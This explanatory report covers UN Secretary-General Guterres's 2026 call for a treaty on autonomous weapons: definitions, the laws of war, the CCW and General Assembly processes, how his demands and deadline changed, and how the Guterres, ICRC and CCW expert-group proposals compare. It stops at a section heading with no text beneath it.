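# António Guterres's 2026 Call to the UN General Assembly for a Ban on Autonomous Weapons

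## What did Guterres tell the General Assembly, and what are autonomous weapons?

On 22 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that people must never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. He was speaking of autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons since 2014 but have not agreed on any binding ones. Guterres wants a treaty with clear prohibitions. Most governments support negotiating one, but some of the strongest military powers do not, and a Secretary-General cannot compel them.

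### The address of 22 September 2026

Guterres spoke at the start of the General Debate, the week in late September when presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers address the Assembly in New York. The Secretary-General speaks before them and reports on the state of the world. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026) summarises this year's report as a plea for a "networked" world of many powers under shared rules. It was Guterres's last, because his second five-year term ends on 31 December. Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*, counted nearly 130 world leaders in New York. China's president, Xi Jinping, and the leaders of India, Germany and South Africa stayed away.

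The speech had a single theme, which was who holds power, who lacks it and how it is moving. According to a Russian text of the address in ИноСМИ's *Путь к многополярности* (2026), Guterres described three shifts. Power is moving between states as new centres of influence rise, and from governments to a small group of corporations and individuals. People are also increasingly giving up control to machines. He told the Assembly that AI agents are behaving less and less predictably, and that lethal autonomous weapons are passing from science fiction into military reality. Louis (2026), in *UN chief warns of humans handing power to machines*, led with that last warning.

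Guterres returned to autonomous weapons later in the speech, when he discussed artificial intelligence. AI was one of four "tests of power" he had set out, along with war and peace, wealth and inequality, and the climate. WAM's *Guterres urges world leaders to de-escalate conflicts, strengthen dialogue* (2026) reports that he asked for stronger nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation, the protection of civilians and respect for the UN Charter in the part on peace and security. Placing autonomous weapons under AI is a little awkward, because the forums that could produce a treaty on them are disarmament forums, and a weapon can be autonomous without containing any AI.

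*UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) gives the fullest account of the AI passage. Guterres argued that the danger lay in technology without accountability, not in technology itself. He drew a comparison with the Cold War, when hostile governments built channels to avoid misunderstandings and contain escalation over nuclear weapons. He asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards. He also asked for "responsible pacing" of AI development and an international framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight.

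He then picked out two matters on which he thought agreement should be easy. One was that children must not become test subjects for unregulated systems. On the other, he said, "let us resolve that life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines." He added, "Killer robots must have no place in our future." ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes both sentences identically.

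Those two sentences state a principle but don't define the weapons, name a negotiating forum or set a date. Guterres stated his demand on other occasions around the same time. In July he said that machines that take a life without human control "must be banned by international law", as Common Dreams reported. In November he asked states for a "legally binding instrument" with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", in a message quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). Such an instrument is a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. "No place in our future" suggests that every such weapon should go, whereas a treaty of prohibitions and restrictions would outlaw some and allow others under conditions.

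Donald Trump, speaking to the same Assembly, described advanced AI as a contest. According to Moyo, he said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised that the United States would monitor the risks. He was talking about economic and geopolitical rivalry, not weapons. The disagreement is still relevant to weapons because a government that sees a technology as a race has reason to be wary of limits on its own use of it.

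### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on what the weapon looks like or how sophisticated its software is.

One example of an autonomous weapon is a small armed aircraft built to destroy air-defence radars. Its operators decide where it will fly and for how long, and load a target profile, the set of sensor readings that will trigger a strike. The profile might be radio signals of a certain frequency and pattern. Once launched, the aircraft circles over the area until its receiver picks up signals that fit, and then it dives at their source. The operators chose the kind of target but not this particular radar, and they may not have known that it was there or what stood next to it. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons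 concerns this gap between the general choice a person makes beforehand and the particular strike that follows.

People make every decision about force when a drone is remotely piloted. A crew on the ground, sometimes thousands of kilometres away, watches the video feed, decides what to attack and releases the missile. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, although newspapers often print pictures of one beside stories about autonomous weapons. It may take off, navigate and land by itself, but flying is not one of the two functions that define an autonomous weapon.

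Decision-support systems can also be confused with autonomous weapons. These programs analyze intelligence and propose targets or plans to people, who then decide whether to attack. The software does much of the selecting, and a hurried officer may approve its proposals with little scrutiny. The system is still not an autonomous weapon under the functional definition, because a person decides whether to strike. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not address how much judgment that person exercises.

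| System | Who or what picks the particular target | What sets off the strike | Autonomous by function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The crew, from a video feed | A crew member fires | No |
| Decision-support system | A person, from proposals that software makes | A person orders the attack | No |
| Homing missile fired at one chosen aircraft | The pilot who fires it | The missile follows that aircraft | No |
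| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | The gun's computer, from radar tracks | The computer fires | Yes |
| Armed aircraft that hunts for radars | Its software, from signals that fit the profile | The software starts the dive | Yes |
| Sea mine with a magnetic sensor | The sensor, when a ship passes | The sensor closes the firing circuit | Yes, though some would leave mines out |

A small difference in software can determine whether a weapon meets the definition. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck on the screen and software then steers the drone through the last few hundred metres because jamming has cut the radio link. The drone falls outside the definition because the pilot selected the target. It would meet the definition if the same software could look for another truck after losing the first, but an inspector could not tell the two drones apart from the outside. An inspector would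 have the same problem with a weapon that has a switch for manual and automatic modes, since whether it is autonomous may depend on the mode in use.

The definition does not mention artificial intelligence. For decades, navies have used guns that track incoming missiles by radar and, in automatic mode, open fire according to fixed rules about speed and heading. Sea mines are even simpler. Their "profile" is a disturbance in a magnetic field, and they will sink a hospital ship as readily as a warship. AI programs trained on large collections of images can pick out vehicles or people in settings too varied for fixed rules. But even the engineers who built such a program cannot always predict how it will respond to a scene unlike those in its training data. A rule covering every autonomous weapon would include equipment that navies have long relied on to protect their crews, but limiting the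 rule to AI would leave out some autonomous weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which favours new law, and the US Defense Department, whose government opposes a treaty, both use the functional definition. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012, describes a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Support on both sides of the treaty debate makes the definition a reasonable starting point, but it has no legal standing because states have never agreed on a definition in any treaty.

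Other descriptions add conditions to the two functions of selecting and engaging a target. Guterres, in the July remarks that Common Dreams quotes, spoke of machines that do both and take a life "without human control and judgment". UN News' *'Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant'* (2025) describes machines that can take human lives without human oversight. These conditions could exclude some weapons that select and strike targets by themselves. A gun that shoots down missiles is not meant to take a life, and the operators of a weapon that hunts for radars for 20 minutes over empty desert could fairly claim to control it through the limits they have set on time and place. In this debate, human control means the judgement and the power to intervene that a treaty would require over the use of force, and governments dispute how much of either is enough.

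UN documents usually refer to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but the word "lethal" is also a problem, because whether a weapon kills depends as much on how it is used as on the weapon itself. The same device can wreck an empty truck or kill a driver. The laws of war also protect people whom a weapon would only wound.

These differences in definition affect whether governments support a ban. A government can endorse one without giving up anything if it defines autonomous weapons narrowly enough, for example as machines that nobody could ever switch off. A government that assumes a broad definition may refuse to negotiate because it fears a ban would cover its missile defences. Two delegations whose countries have fairly similar military plans can therefore vote in opposite ways because they use the same phrase to mean different things.

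### The laws of war and the forums for changing them

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, applies to every armed conflict and every weapon used in it, including autonomous weapons. It rests mainly on the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their additional protocols of 1977 and long-standing custom. Three of its duties matter most here. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and direct force only at the former. They must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. They must also take feasible precautions, including checking what the target is and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

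The law places these duties on people and states. Someone using a rifle or a piloted drone can apply them to a particular target at the moment of firing, but the person who activates an autonomous weapon has to apply them beforehand to everything the weapon might meet while it is running. Governments that want a treaty think this calls for new rules, while those that oppose one tend to think the existing duties are enough if properly applied.

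The ICRC is the organisation most closely associated with this body of law. It was founded in 1863, is based in Geneva and is not part of the UN. The Geneva Conventions give it specific tasks, such as visiting prisoners of war. It also promotes the law and proposes improvements, but it cannot legislate. In August 2026 it joined the UN in urging countries to adopt bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, as Fortune's *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reported.

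Within the UN system, states deal with the matter in two places, which work by very different rules.

The General Assembly, where Guterres spoke, consists of all 193 UN member states, with one vote each. Its resolutions show what most governments want and can start a negotiation, but they are binding only on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. The Assembly leaves most of the drafting to committees on which every member state sits. The First Committee handles disarmament and meets every autumn. Delegations propose draft resolutions there and vote on them, and the drafts that pass go to the full Assembly for another vote.

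In November 2025, the First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It was the third such resolution in three years, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty. Another campaign group, Reaching Critical Will, complains that the committee has become a "resolution-generating machine" where states submit much the same texts year after year. The complaint has some merit, since the vote shows the majority's position clearly but places no new obligations on the five states that opposed it. The 2025 resolution did, however, try to advance the process by calling on the other forum to finish the elements of a possible instrument, with a view to future negotiations.

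That other forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. "Conventional" here means not nuclear, chemical or biological. The convention provides a framework, and the rules are in protocols that states attach to it, each on one kind of weapon: landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few others. A protocol on autonomous weapons would fit easily into this framework. Member states have discussed the subject under the CCW since 2014, as Global Issues' *'Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant'* (2025) notes.

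The obstacle is the CCW's consensus rule, which in diplomatic practice means that a proposal passes only if no state party formally objects. The United States, Russia and Israel are all parties, and all three voted against the Assembly's 2026 resolution calling for negotiations, Hürriyet Daily News reported. The resolution still passed by a large majority, but in the CCW any one of the three could block a proposal. Supporters of the rule make a serious argument that a protocol adopted by consensus would have the consent of the states that build the weapons, which would make it hard for those states to disown it later.

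A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work in the CCW. Its members are government delegations rather than independent experts, though campaigners, academics and the ICRC may attend and comment. In September 2026 the group adopted an "elements text", a draft of what a future instrument might contain, but did not settle whether that instrument would be legally binding. The text then went to the CCW's Review Conference, a meeting of the parties held every five years, which took place in Geneva that November.

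### What a Secretary-General can do

Guterres has no vote in any of these bodies. The UN Charter calls the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer". The Secretary-General runs the Secretariat, which is the UN's permanent staff, reports to the Assembly each year on the organisation's work, and carries out tasks that the member states assign. Article 99 adds one political power, which is to alert the Security Council to any matter that the Secretary-General thinks may threaten international peace and security. The 15-member Council can pass resolutions that bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) can veto them.

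The office can nevertheless do much to shape a debate, partly through its reports. When the Assembly asked Guterres to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, his staff received 58 submissions from states and groups of states. Stop Killer Robots found that 47 states favoured some form of prohibition or regulation, according to Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. It also found several prominent countries opposed or undecided, including China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Such a report does not bind governments, but it puts on record positions they might have preferred to leave vague. This one also gave Guterres an opportunity to add his own recommendations.

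A Secretary-General can also host consultations, offer the UN's rooms and staff, issue joint appeals with bodies such as the ICRC, and speak to an audience that few other people can reach. By September 2026, these were most of the options Guterres had left. His term had three months to run, and ABC News noted that three straw polls in the Security Council had not produced a clear favourite among eight candidates to succeed him.

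Guterres cannot make law. Only states can negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty, and it generally binds only those that do. He cannot table a resolution in the First Committee, overrule an objection in the CCW, order an army to withdraw a weapon or punish states for delay. Global Issues reported in May 2025 that he was asking member states to set clear regulations and prohibitions on autonomous weapons by 2026, but no government was obliged to meet that deadline.

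## How did a ban become Guterres's cause, with a 2026 deadline?

Guterres had been condemning autonomous weapons for eight years when he gave his last address to the General Assembly, but he had first asked for a treaty by 2026 only three years earlier. His moral judgement barely changed over those eight years, while his demands on governments grew until the summer of 2026, when he stopped setting a deadline.

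### From moral objection to a call for a ban

Guterres took office in January 2017. That March, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017), now called Stop Killer Robots, wrote to him about its contacts with UN disarmament officials. The campaign also welcomed the priority that his advisory board on disarmament was giving to fully autonomous weapons.

Guterres's first known criticism of autonomous weapons before the Assembly came in September 2018, when his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018) called the prospect of machines with the discretion and power to take human life "morally repugnant". He did not ask for a ban. He said that he was encouraged by ten possible guiding principles the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had drawn up the month before, and that states needed to do more work.

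Six weeks later, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, he said that such machines were "politically unacceptable" as well as morally repugnant, and "should be banned by international law". The speech, which the UN published as *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant*, appears to contain his first explicit call for a ban. In an interview with Reuters the same day, he presented the idea as his own opinion (Bugge, 2018).

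Guterres's Lisbon speech seems at odds with his later request for a weapons treaty. Shortly after calling for the ban, he told his audience that treaties were usually the wrong tool for new technology, because by the time states had negotiated, ratified and implemented one, "everything is already very different". He preferred platforms where governments, companies and scientists could agree on codes of conduct. He allowed that some areas needed international law, and evidently counted weapons among them, but he didn't explain how a weapons treaty would avoid that problem.

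Guterres was more careful when he addressed the diplomats who would have to write any rules. In *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*, his message to the expert group in March 2019, he repeated that international law should prohibit such machines. He added that he knew of no state or armed force in favour of fully autonomous weapons that can take human life. But he observed that some delegations wanted new law while others preferred political measures and guidelines, and he left it to them to "narrow these differences". He probably held back because taking sides at the start of a session would have risked annoying delegations whose agreement the group needed.

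Guterres asked for even less in December 2021, in a message to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. According to JURIST's *UN chief calls for action against autonomous weapons* (2021), he wanted an ambitious plan to establish "restrictions on the use of certain types" of autonomous weapons, and he urged the convention's members to work quickly.

### Where the 2026 deadline came from

The 2026 deadline first appeared in July 2023, in the United Nations' policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. This brief was one of a series Guterres wrote to prepare for the Summit of the Future, a 2024 meeting of world leaders on international cooperation. He recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reported that he also announced the target to the Security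 Council.

Guterres adopted a demand that many governments had already made, adding the authority of his office and a 2026 deadline. WILPF UK (2023), the British section of a women's peace organisation, noted that his call followed extensive consultations and a joint statement by 70 states at the Assembly. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations. By October, Human Rights Watch counted 100 states, about half the UN's membership, on record in favour of negotiating a treaty.

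In the brief's passage on these weapons, Guterres gave no reason for choosing 2026. He may have chosen it because the next CCW Review Conference was due that year, or because his term would end that December. The expert group's mandate cannot explain his choice, because states extended it to the end of 2026 only later in 2023, after he had named the year. The mandate's expiry is why SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, called the end of 2026 "a critical juncture".

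In October 2023 Guterres gained an ally in Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. Their *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* of the ICRC asked world leaders to launch negotiations on a treaty and conclude them by 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, announced the call in *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), but its headline included only the request to launch negotiations, with the words "as soon as possible".

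The joint appeal also gave the campaign a more legal argument than Guterres had usually made. He and Spoljaric accepted that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. They argued that without a specific agreement, states can disagree about how the general rules apply, so new rules would clarify the existing law as well as strengthen it. This is at least a partial answer to governments that consider the present law sufficient, because they can still disagree with one another about what it requires.

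### The 2024 report

The General Assembly asked for governments' views two months after the appeal. It adopted Resolution 78/241 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Austria had put forward the resolution, which asked about humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

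The resulting report, which Guterres released on 6 August 2024, summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. The Arms Control Association, one of those organisations, reported that he found "widespread recognition" that human control is essential for accountability and compliance with the law. He also found a strong sense that time for preventive action was running out, and he repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. However, he recorded that some governments wanted to keep the discussion entirely within the CCW, while others wanted to pursue a treaty elsewhere, for instance in the General Assembly.

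He soon used the report to support his demand. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*, a message to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, he said it showed "widespread agreement on some fundamental principles". The first was that human control over the use of force is essential, and the second that time was running out.

The report supports that claim less firmly than he implied. The 73 states make up fewer than two-fifths of the UN's members, and governments that made submissions may care more about the subject than those that did not. More importantly, a government can agree that human control is essential and still believe that existing law ensures it, so the submissions were better evidence of agreement on the principle than on a treaty.

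### Did "banned" become "prohibitions and restrictions"?

In his Lisbon speech, Guterres wanted a ban. Eight years later, in his November 2026 message to the CCW, he asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions", which might suggest that he had softened. The Associated Press wrote in August 2026, in a story that Fortune carried, that his latest appeal with the ICRC "stops short of calling for a blanket ban".

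That description is accurate, but it also fits the 2023 appeal. The table organizes his main statements by what he was describing.

| Date and audience | His wording | What he was describing | Timing he asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018, technology conference | "banned by international law" | Machines with the power and discretion to kill | None |
| March 2019, CCW expert group | "prohibited by international law" | Machines that kill without human involvement | None |
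| December 2021, CCW Review Conference | "restrictions on the use of certain types" | A plan for the CCW's work | Swift progress |
| July 2023, UN member states | Prohibit some, "regulate all other types" | A treaty | Conclude by 2026 |
| October 2023, world leaders, with the ICRC | "prohibited by international law" | Machines that kill without human involvement | None for this sentence |
| The same appeal | "clear prohibitions and restrictions" | A treaty | Launch talks and conclude by 2026 |
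| May 2025, New York consultations | "banned by international law" | Machines that kill without human control | Conclude a treaty by 2026 |
| September 2025, Security Council | "a ban" | Weapons operating without human control | Conclude a treaty by 2026 |
| July 2026, AI governance meeting | "banned by international law" | Machines that kill without human control and judgement | None |
| August 2026, states, with the ICRC | "clear prohibitions and restrictions" | A treaty | Begin negotiating now |
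| 16 November 2026, CCW Review Conference | "clear prohibitions and restrictions" | A treaty | Move towards negotiating |

From 2023 onwards, Guterres used "ban" for machines that kill without human control and "prohibitions and restrictions" for a treaty that would also cover other autonomous weapons. The two phrases are compatible, and he used both ideas in the October 2023 appeal. He was still calling for a ban in July 2026, when he told the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that international law "must" ban these machines, slightly stronger than the "should" he used in 2018. The UN published the speech as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

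On the day of the August 2026 appeal, the UN disarmament official Mélanie Régimbal restated Guterres's view that international law should prohibit machines that take lives without human control and judgement (UN Geneva, *Autonomous weapon controls*). The choice between "banned" and "prohibited" does not seem to matter, since UN News, in its account of his May 2025 message, quoted Guterres as saying "prohibited" where the official text has "banned".

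Guterres's demand became broader over time. In 2018 he spoke only about machines that decide to kill, but from 2023 he also wanted rules for all other autonomous weapons. The change is clearest in his messages to the CCW Review Conference, where he suggested restrictions on certain types of weapon in 2021 and asked for a treaty in 2026.

The ban may have become narrower in the July 2023 recommendation. Read literally, the recommendation would prohibit only weapons that no person controls or oversees and that nobody could use lawfully under the laws of war. A weapon that needed no human control but could comply with the law would escape the ban. Guterres probably did not intend this, since he wrote in the preceding paragraph that international law should prohibit machines that take lives without human involvement. But he repeated the double condition in his 2024 report, and a government looking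 for an exemption could use it.

The two joint appeals also differ in how specifically they describe the ban. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric said they wanted to outlaw weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and gave weapons controlled by machine-learning software as an example. In 2026 they left the ban's content to governments. They had less need to supply their own proposals because the expert group had spent those three years on the details, and the two leaders called its work the "ideal basis" for negotiations.

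### From finishing a treaty to starting one

Guterres repeated his call for a ban to the Security Council in December 2024 (UN Geneva, 2024), and in May 2025 he was still asking for a treaty to be concluded by 2026. By then the date already looked doubtful. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, complained at the New York consultations that governments were "not yet negotiating". Guterres still kept to the deadline, telling the Security Council in September 2025 that he wanted a binding instrument "by next year" (UN News, 2025).

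Guterres did not mention the deadline in his Geneva speech of July 2026, but the omission means little. As he told the delegates, the meeting was about civilian AI, and it had no role in negotiating a weapons treaty. He raised autonomous weapons because the same models and chips had "moved onto the battlefield", and urged governments not to wait for an atrocity before acting.

The deadline's omission in August is harder to explain by the audience, because Guterres and Spoljaric were addressing the same governments as in their earlier appeal, which had included the deadline. When they renewed the appeal on the 25th, they wrote that "negotiations must begin now" but gave no date for finishing. They described the CCW Review Conference in November as the clearest available path to a decision to negotiate.

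Guterres and Spoljaric probably dropped the timetable because only four months of 2026 remained and governments had not started to negotiate, which left almost no chance of completing a treaty that year. Governments could still decide to begin negotiations, the other step in the 2023 appeal, and Guterres and Spoljaric kept that request. They did not give up on the treaty or say that governments could take longer over it.

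Guterres used slightly milder words in his video message to the Review Conference on 16 November. He called on delegates to "move towards negotiating" a treaty, Hürriyet Daily News reported, rather than to begin negotiating at once. This looks like a concession to a forum where a single objection could block talks. He still called the weapons "merciless".

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant step but acknowledged that it fell short of what Guterres had expected, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The article described his earlier demand as a call to start negotiations by the end of 2026, which was close to his position in the final months. From 2023 to 2025, however, he had asked governments to finish negotiations by then.

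Three days later Guterres was back at the Security Council. Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, reported that he again called machines that kill without human control "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable" and asked for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. He also asked the companies that supply the technology to recognise that they may bear legal responsibility when their products contribute to violations of international law. He told the Council that when civilians die, the answer must never be that "the algorithm did it". He had used the same line in Geneva in July, when talking about children harmed by commercial AI.

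## What would the ban forbid, and what would it allow?

The treaty Guterres wants would prohibit some autonomous weapons and let armed forces keep the rest under conditions. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, and the word "ban" describes only the first tier. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would stay legal under all three main proposals, but a drone that searches for people to kill would be illegal under one and might be legal under the other two.

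The proposals come from Guterres, the ICRC and the CCW's expert group. Guterres's is a short statement of principles, and the ICRC's is the strictest. The expert group's elements text, adopted in September 2026, is the weakest, but it is the only one that the CCW's members, including the United States, Russia and China, allowed to pass by consensus.

| Clause | Guterres | ICRC | Elements text |
|---|---|---|---|
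| Weapons without human control | Prohibits them if nobody could use them lawfully | Requires human supervision of every weapon it allows | Requires control and human judgement, with no separate prohibition |
| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Prohibits them (2023 appeal) | Prohibits them | July draft prohibited use if users could not anticipate and limit the effects |
| Weapons that target people | No separate rule | Prohibits them | No separate rule |
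| Permitted targets | Limits on type | Only objects that are military by nature | July draft listed limits on type |
| Area, duration and scale | Limits on all three | Limits on all three | July draft listed limits on all three |
| Switching off | Requires the ability | Requires the ability | July draft listed the ability |

### Guterres's two tiers

Guterres's first tier, as he worded it in 2023, covers only weapons that lack human control and cannot be used lawfully. Suppose an army releases a munition over a province for a week, with no radio link, to attack whatever its software classifies as hostile. Nobody could call it back or foresee what it would hit, so nobody could weigh the likely harm to civilians, as the law requires. The munition would meet both conditions and fall in the first tier.

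Most weapons are less extreme, and whether the ban would cover them depends on what counts as human control, which Guterres has not defined. Almost every weapon is under some human control if choosing the area and target profile before launch is enough, but a munition without a radio link is under none after launch if someone must be able to watch and stop each strike. The condition about lawful use adds less than it seems to, because it is already illegal to use a weapon that cannot comply with the law. A treaty would add more if it named the weapons that cannot comply or prohibited states from making them.

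The second tier would cover all other autonomous weapons. In their 2023 appeal, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to limit where, when and for how long they use these weapons, what types of target the weapons attack and how much force they apply. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene in time and switch them off.

The limits on place and time help a commander know in advance what a weapon will encounter. An officer who sends a radar-hunting munition for half an hour over a valley that scouts have watched all morning can predict fairly well what it will find. The officer could not do that for a port over six hours, because ships with radars come and go. A limit on scale caps the number of strikes before a person has to look again. Supervision and an off switch let a person respond to events that the planner did not foresee, such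 as refugees entering the valley. Both usually need a working radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. This condition may therefore be the hardest for armed forces to accept.

The General Assembly has only loosely endorsed a two-tiered approach. A resolution it passed in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3, mentioned such an approach as a possibility, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* (Perrin, 2025). Governments can support that wording while disagreeing about which weapons belong in which tier.

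### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and it would restrict the rest. In 2023, Guterres joined its call to ban the unpredictable ones, but he has not separately called for a ban on those that target people.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes barring states from developing or using an autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted words closely follow the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

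The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not create a serious risk of breaking the law. It is illegal to attack soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a sensor triggered by human shapes or body heat may not detect either condition. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, which under human rights law may use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

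The ICRC's proposed prohibition would still allow autonomous weapons to strike crewed tanks and warships. The prohibition depends on what the sensor looks for, so a weapon that looks for the shape of a tank would remain legal even though it kills the people inside.

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons that are not banned to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The laws of war also permit attacks on ordinary objects while an enemy uses them for military purposes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries troops and is protected again afterwards. Software that recognises buses cannot determine whether one is carrying troops, whereas a tank is always a military object. Earlier drafts of the elements text included this limit on targets, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked the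 group to restore it.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, objects to the ICRC's reasoning in Articles of War's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Sari points out that the ICRC treats an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, and expects that person to be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful. But the duty to verify a target concerns a particular object, and at activation nobody knows which object that will be. A person can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari argues that if only people may make these judgements, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful, which is not the ICRC's position.

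The objection is good, but it counts more against the ICRC's theory than against its proposed rules. Limiting attacks to a short list of unmistakably military targets, in a small area and for a short time, makes mistakes less likely whether a person or a machine does the checking.

### What the expert group adopted

The elements text opens with a working definition of an autonomous weapon, which the group calls a "characterisation". It also includes prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement, measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability.

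The characterisation took years to write. In November 2024 the group provisionally described a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without human intervention, according to the US Congressional Research Service (2025). States dropped "identify" in May 2025 and brought it back that December, when the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used "identify, select, and engage". The change from "and/or" to "and" could matter a good deal. If an operator confirms that the objects on a screen are vehicles and leaves the software to decide which one to hit, a government could claim that the system does not "identify" targets by itself and so is not an autonomous weapon.

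The final characterisation makes that claim harder to defend. Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that delegations understood the words "is capable of" to apply to the whole paragraph, according to a United Nations transcript. A system that can perform the three functions by itself is therefore covered, whatever its intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

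A weapon also does not have to kill to meet the definition. Israel, Japan and Greece wanted to add the words "with lethal force", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 1 September. Belgium feared that the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and weapons meant only to injure. A separate subparagraph addressed this concern, and In den Bosch read the two together as covering any system with the stated capability.

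The characterisation has one large exception, for systems used when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. In den Bosch gave the example of a particular military formation they had identified. The exception does not apply if they name only a category of targets and the system decides which members to attack.

The prohibitions seem to add little to existing law. The July draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires, which is close to the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted version as restricting systems that cannot comply with the law. Neither that account nor the chair's summary mentions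 the ICRC's two additions. A contributor to Articles of War, a forum run by a law institute at West Point, judged that the group's report does little more than restate international humanitarian law.

The text also lacks an equivalent of Guterres's first tier. In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticized the draft for instructing states to preserve human control without clearly prohibiting weapons that inherently lack it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, contains in den Bosch's summary of the adopted text, which lists a requirement of control but no such prohibition.

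The July draft explained the requirement in some detail. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group, lists the measures:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

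The adopted text still specifies how people exercise control, according to In den Bosch, but governments interpret the requirement differently. Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In den Bosch and Türkiye used the phrase "control and human judgment" for the final version, which attaches it only to "judgment". Türkiye added that the phrase sets no standard beyond existing law, does not require constant, direct control, and allows a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a person authorised earlier. A week later, Russia wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state. Under those interpretations, a government could meet the requirement largely through its planning before launch.

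The group made several cuts to the text in its last week. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version omits references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that it refers to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. The organization named Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. In den Bosch had already deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt partly with manufacturing. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, according to the United Nations transcript for 3 September.

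In den Bosch's summary refers instead to a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. That is a lower standard than the cut words set, since an operator may understand a weapon well enough to know that it is unreliable. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, but those states had endorsed versions written before these cuts.

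### Four weapons under the three proposals

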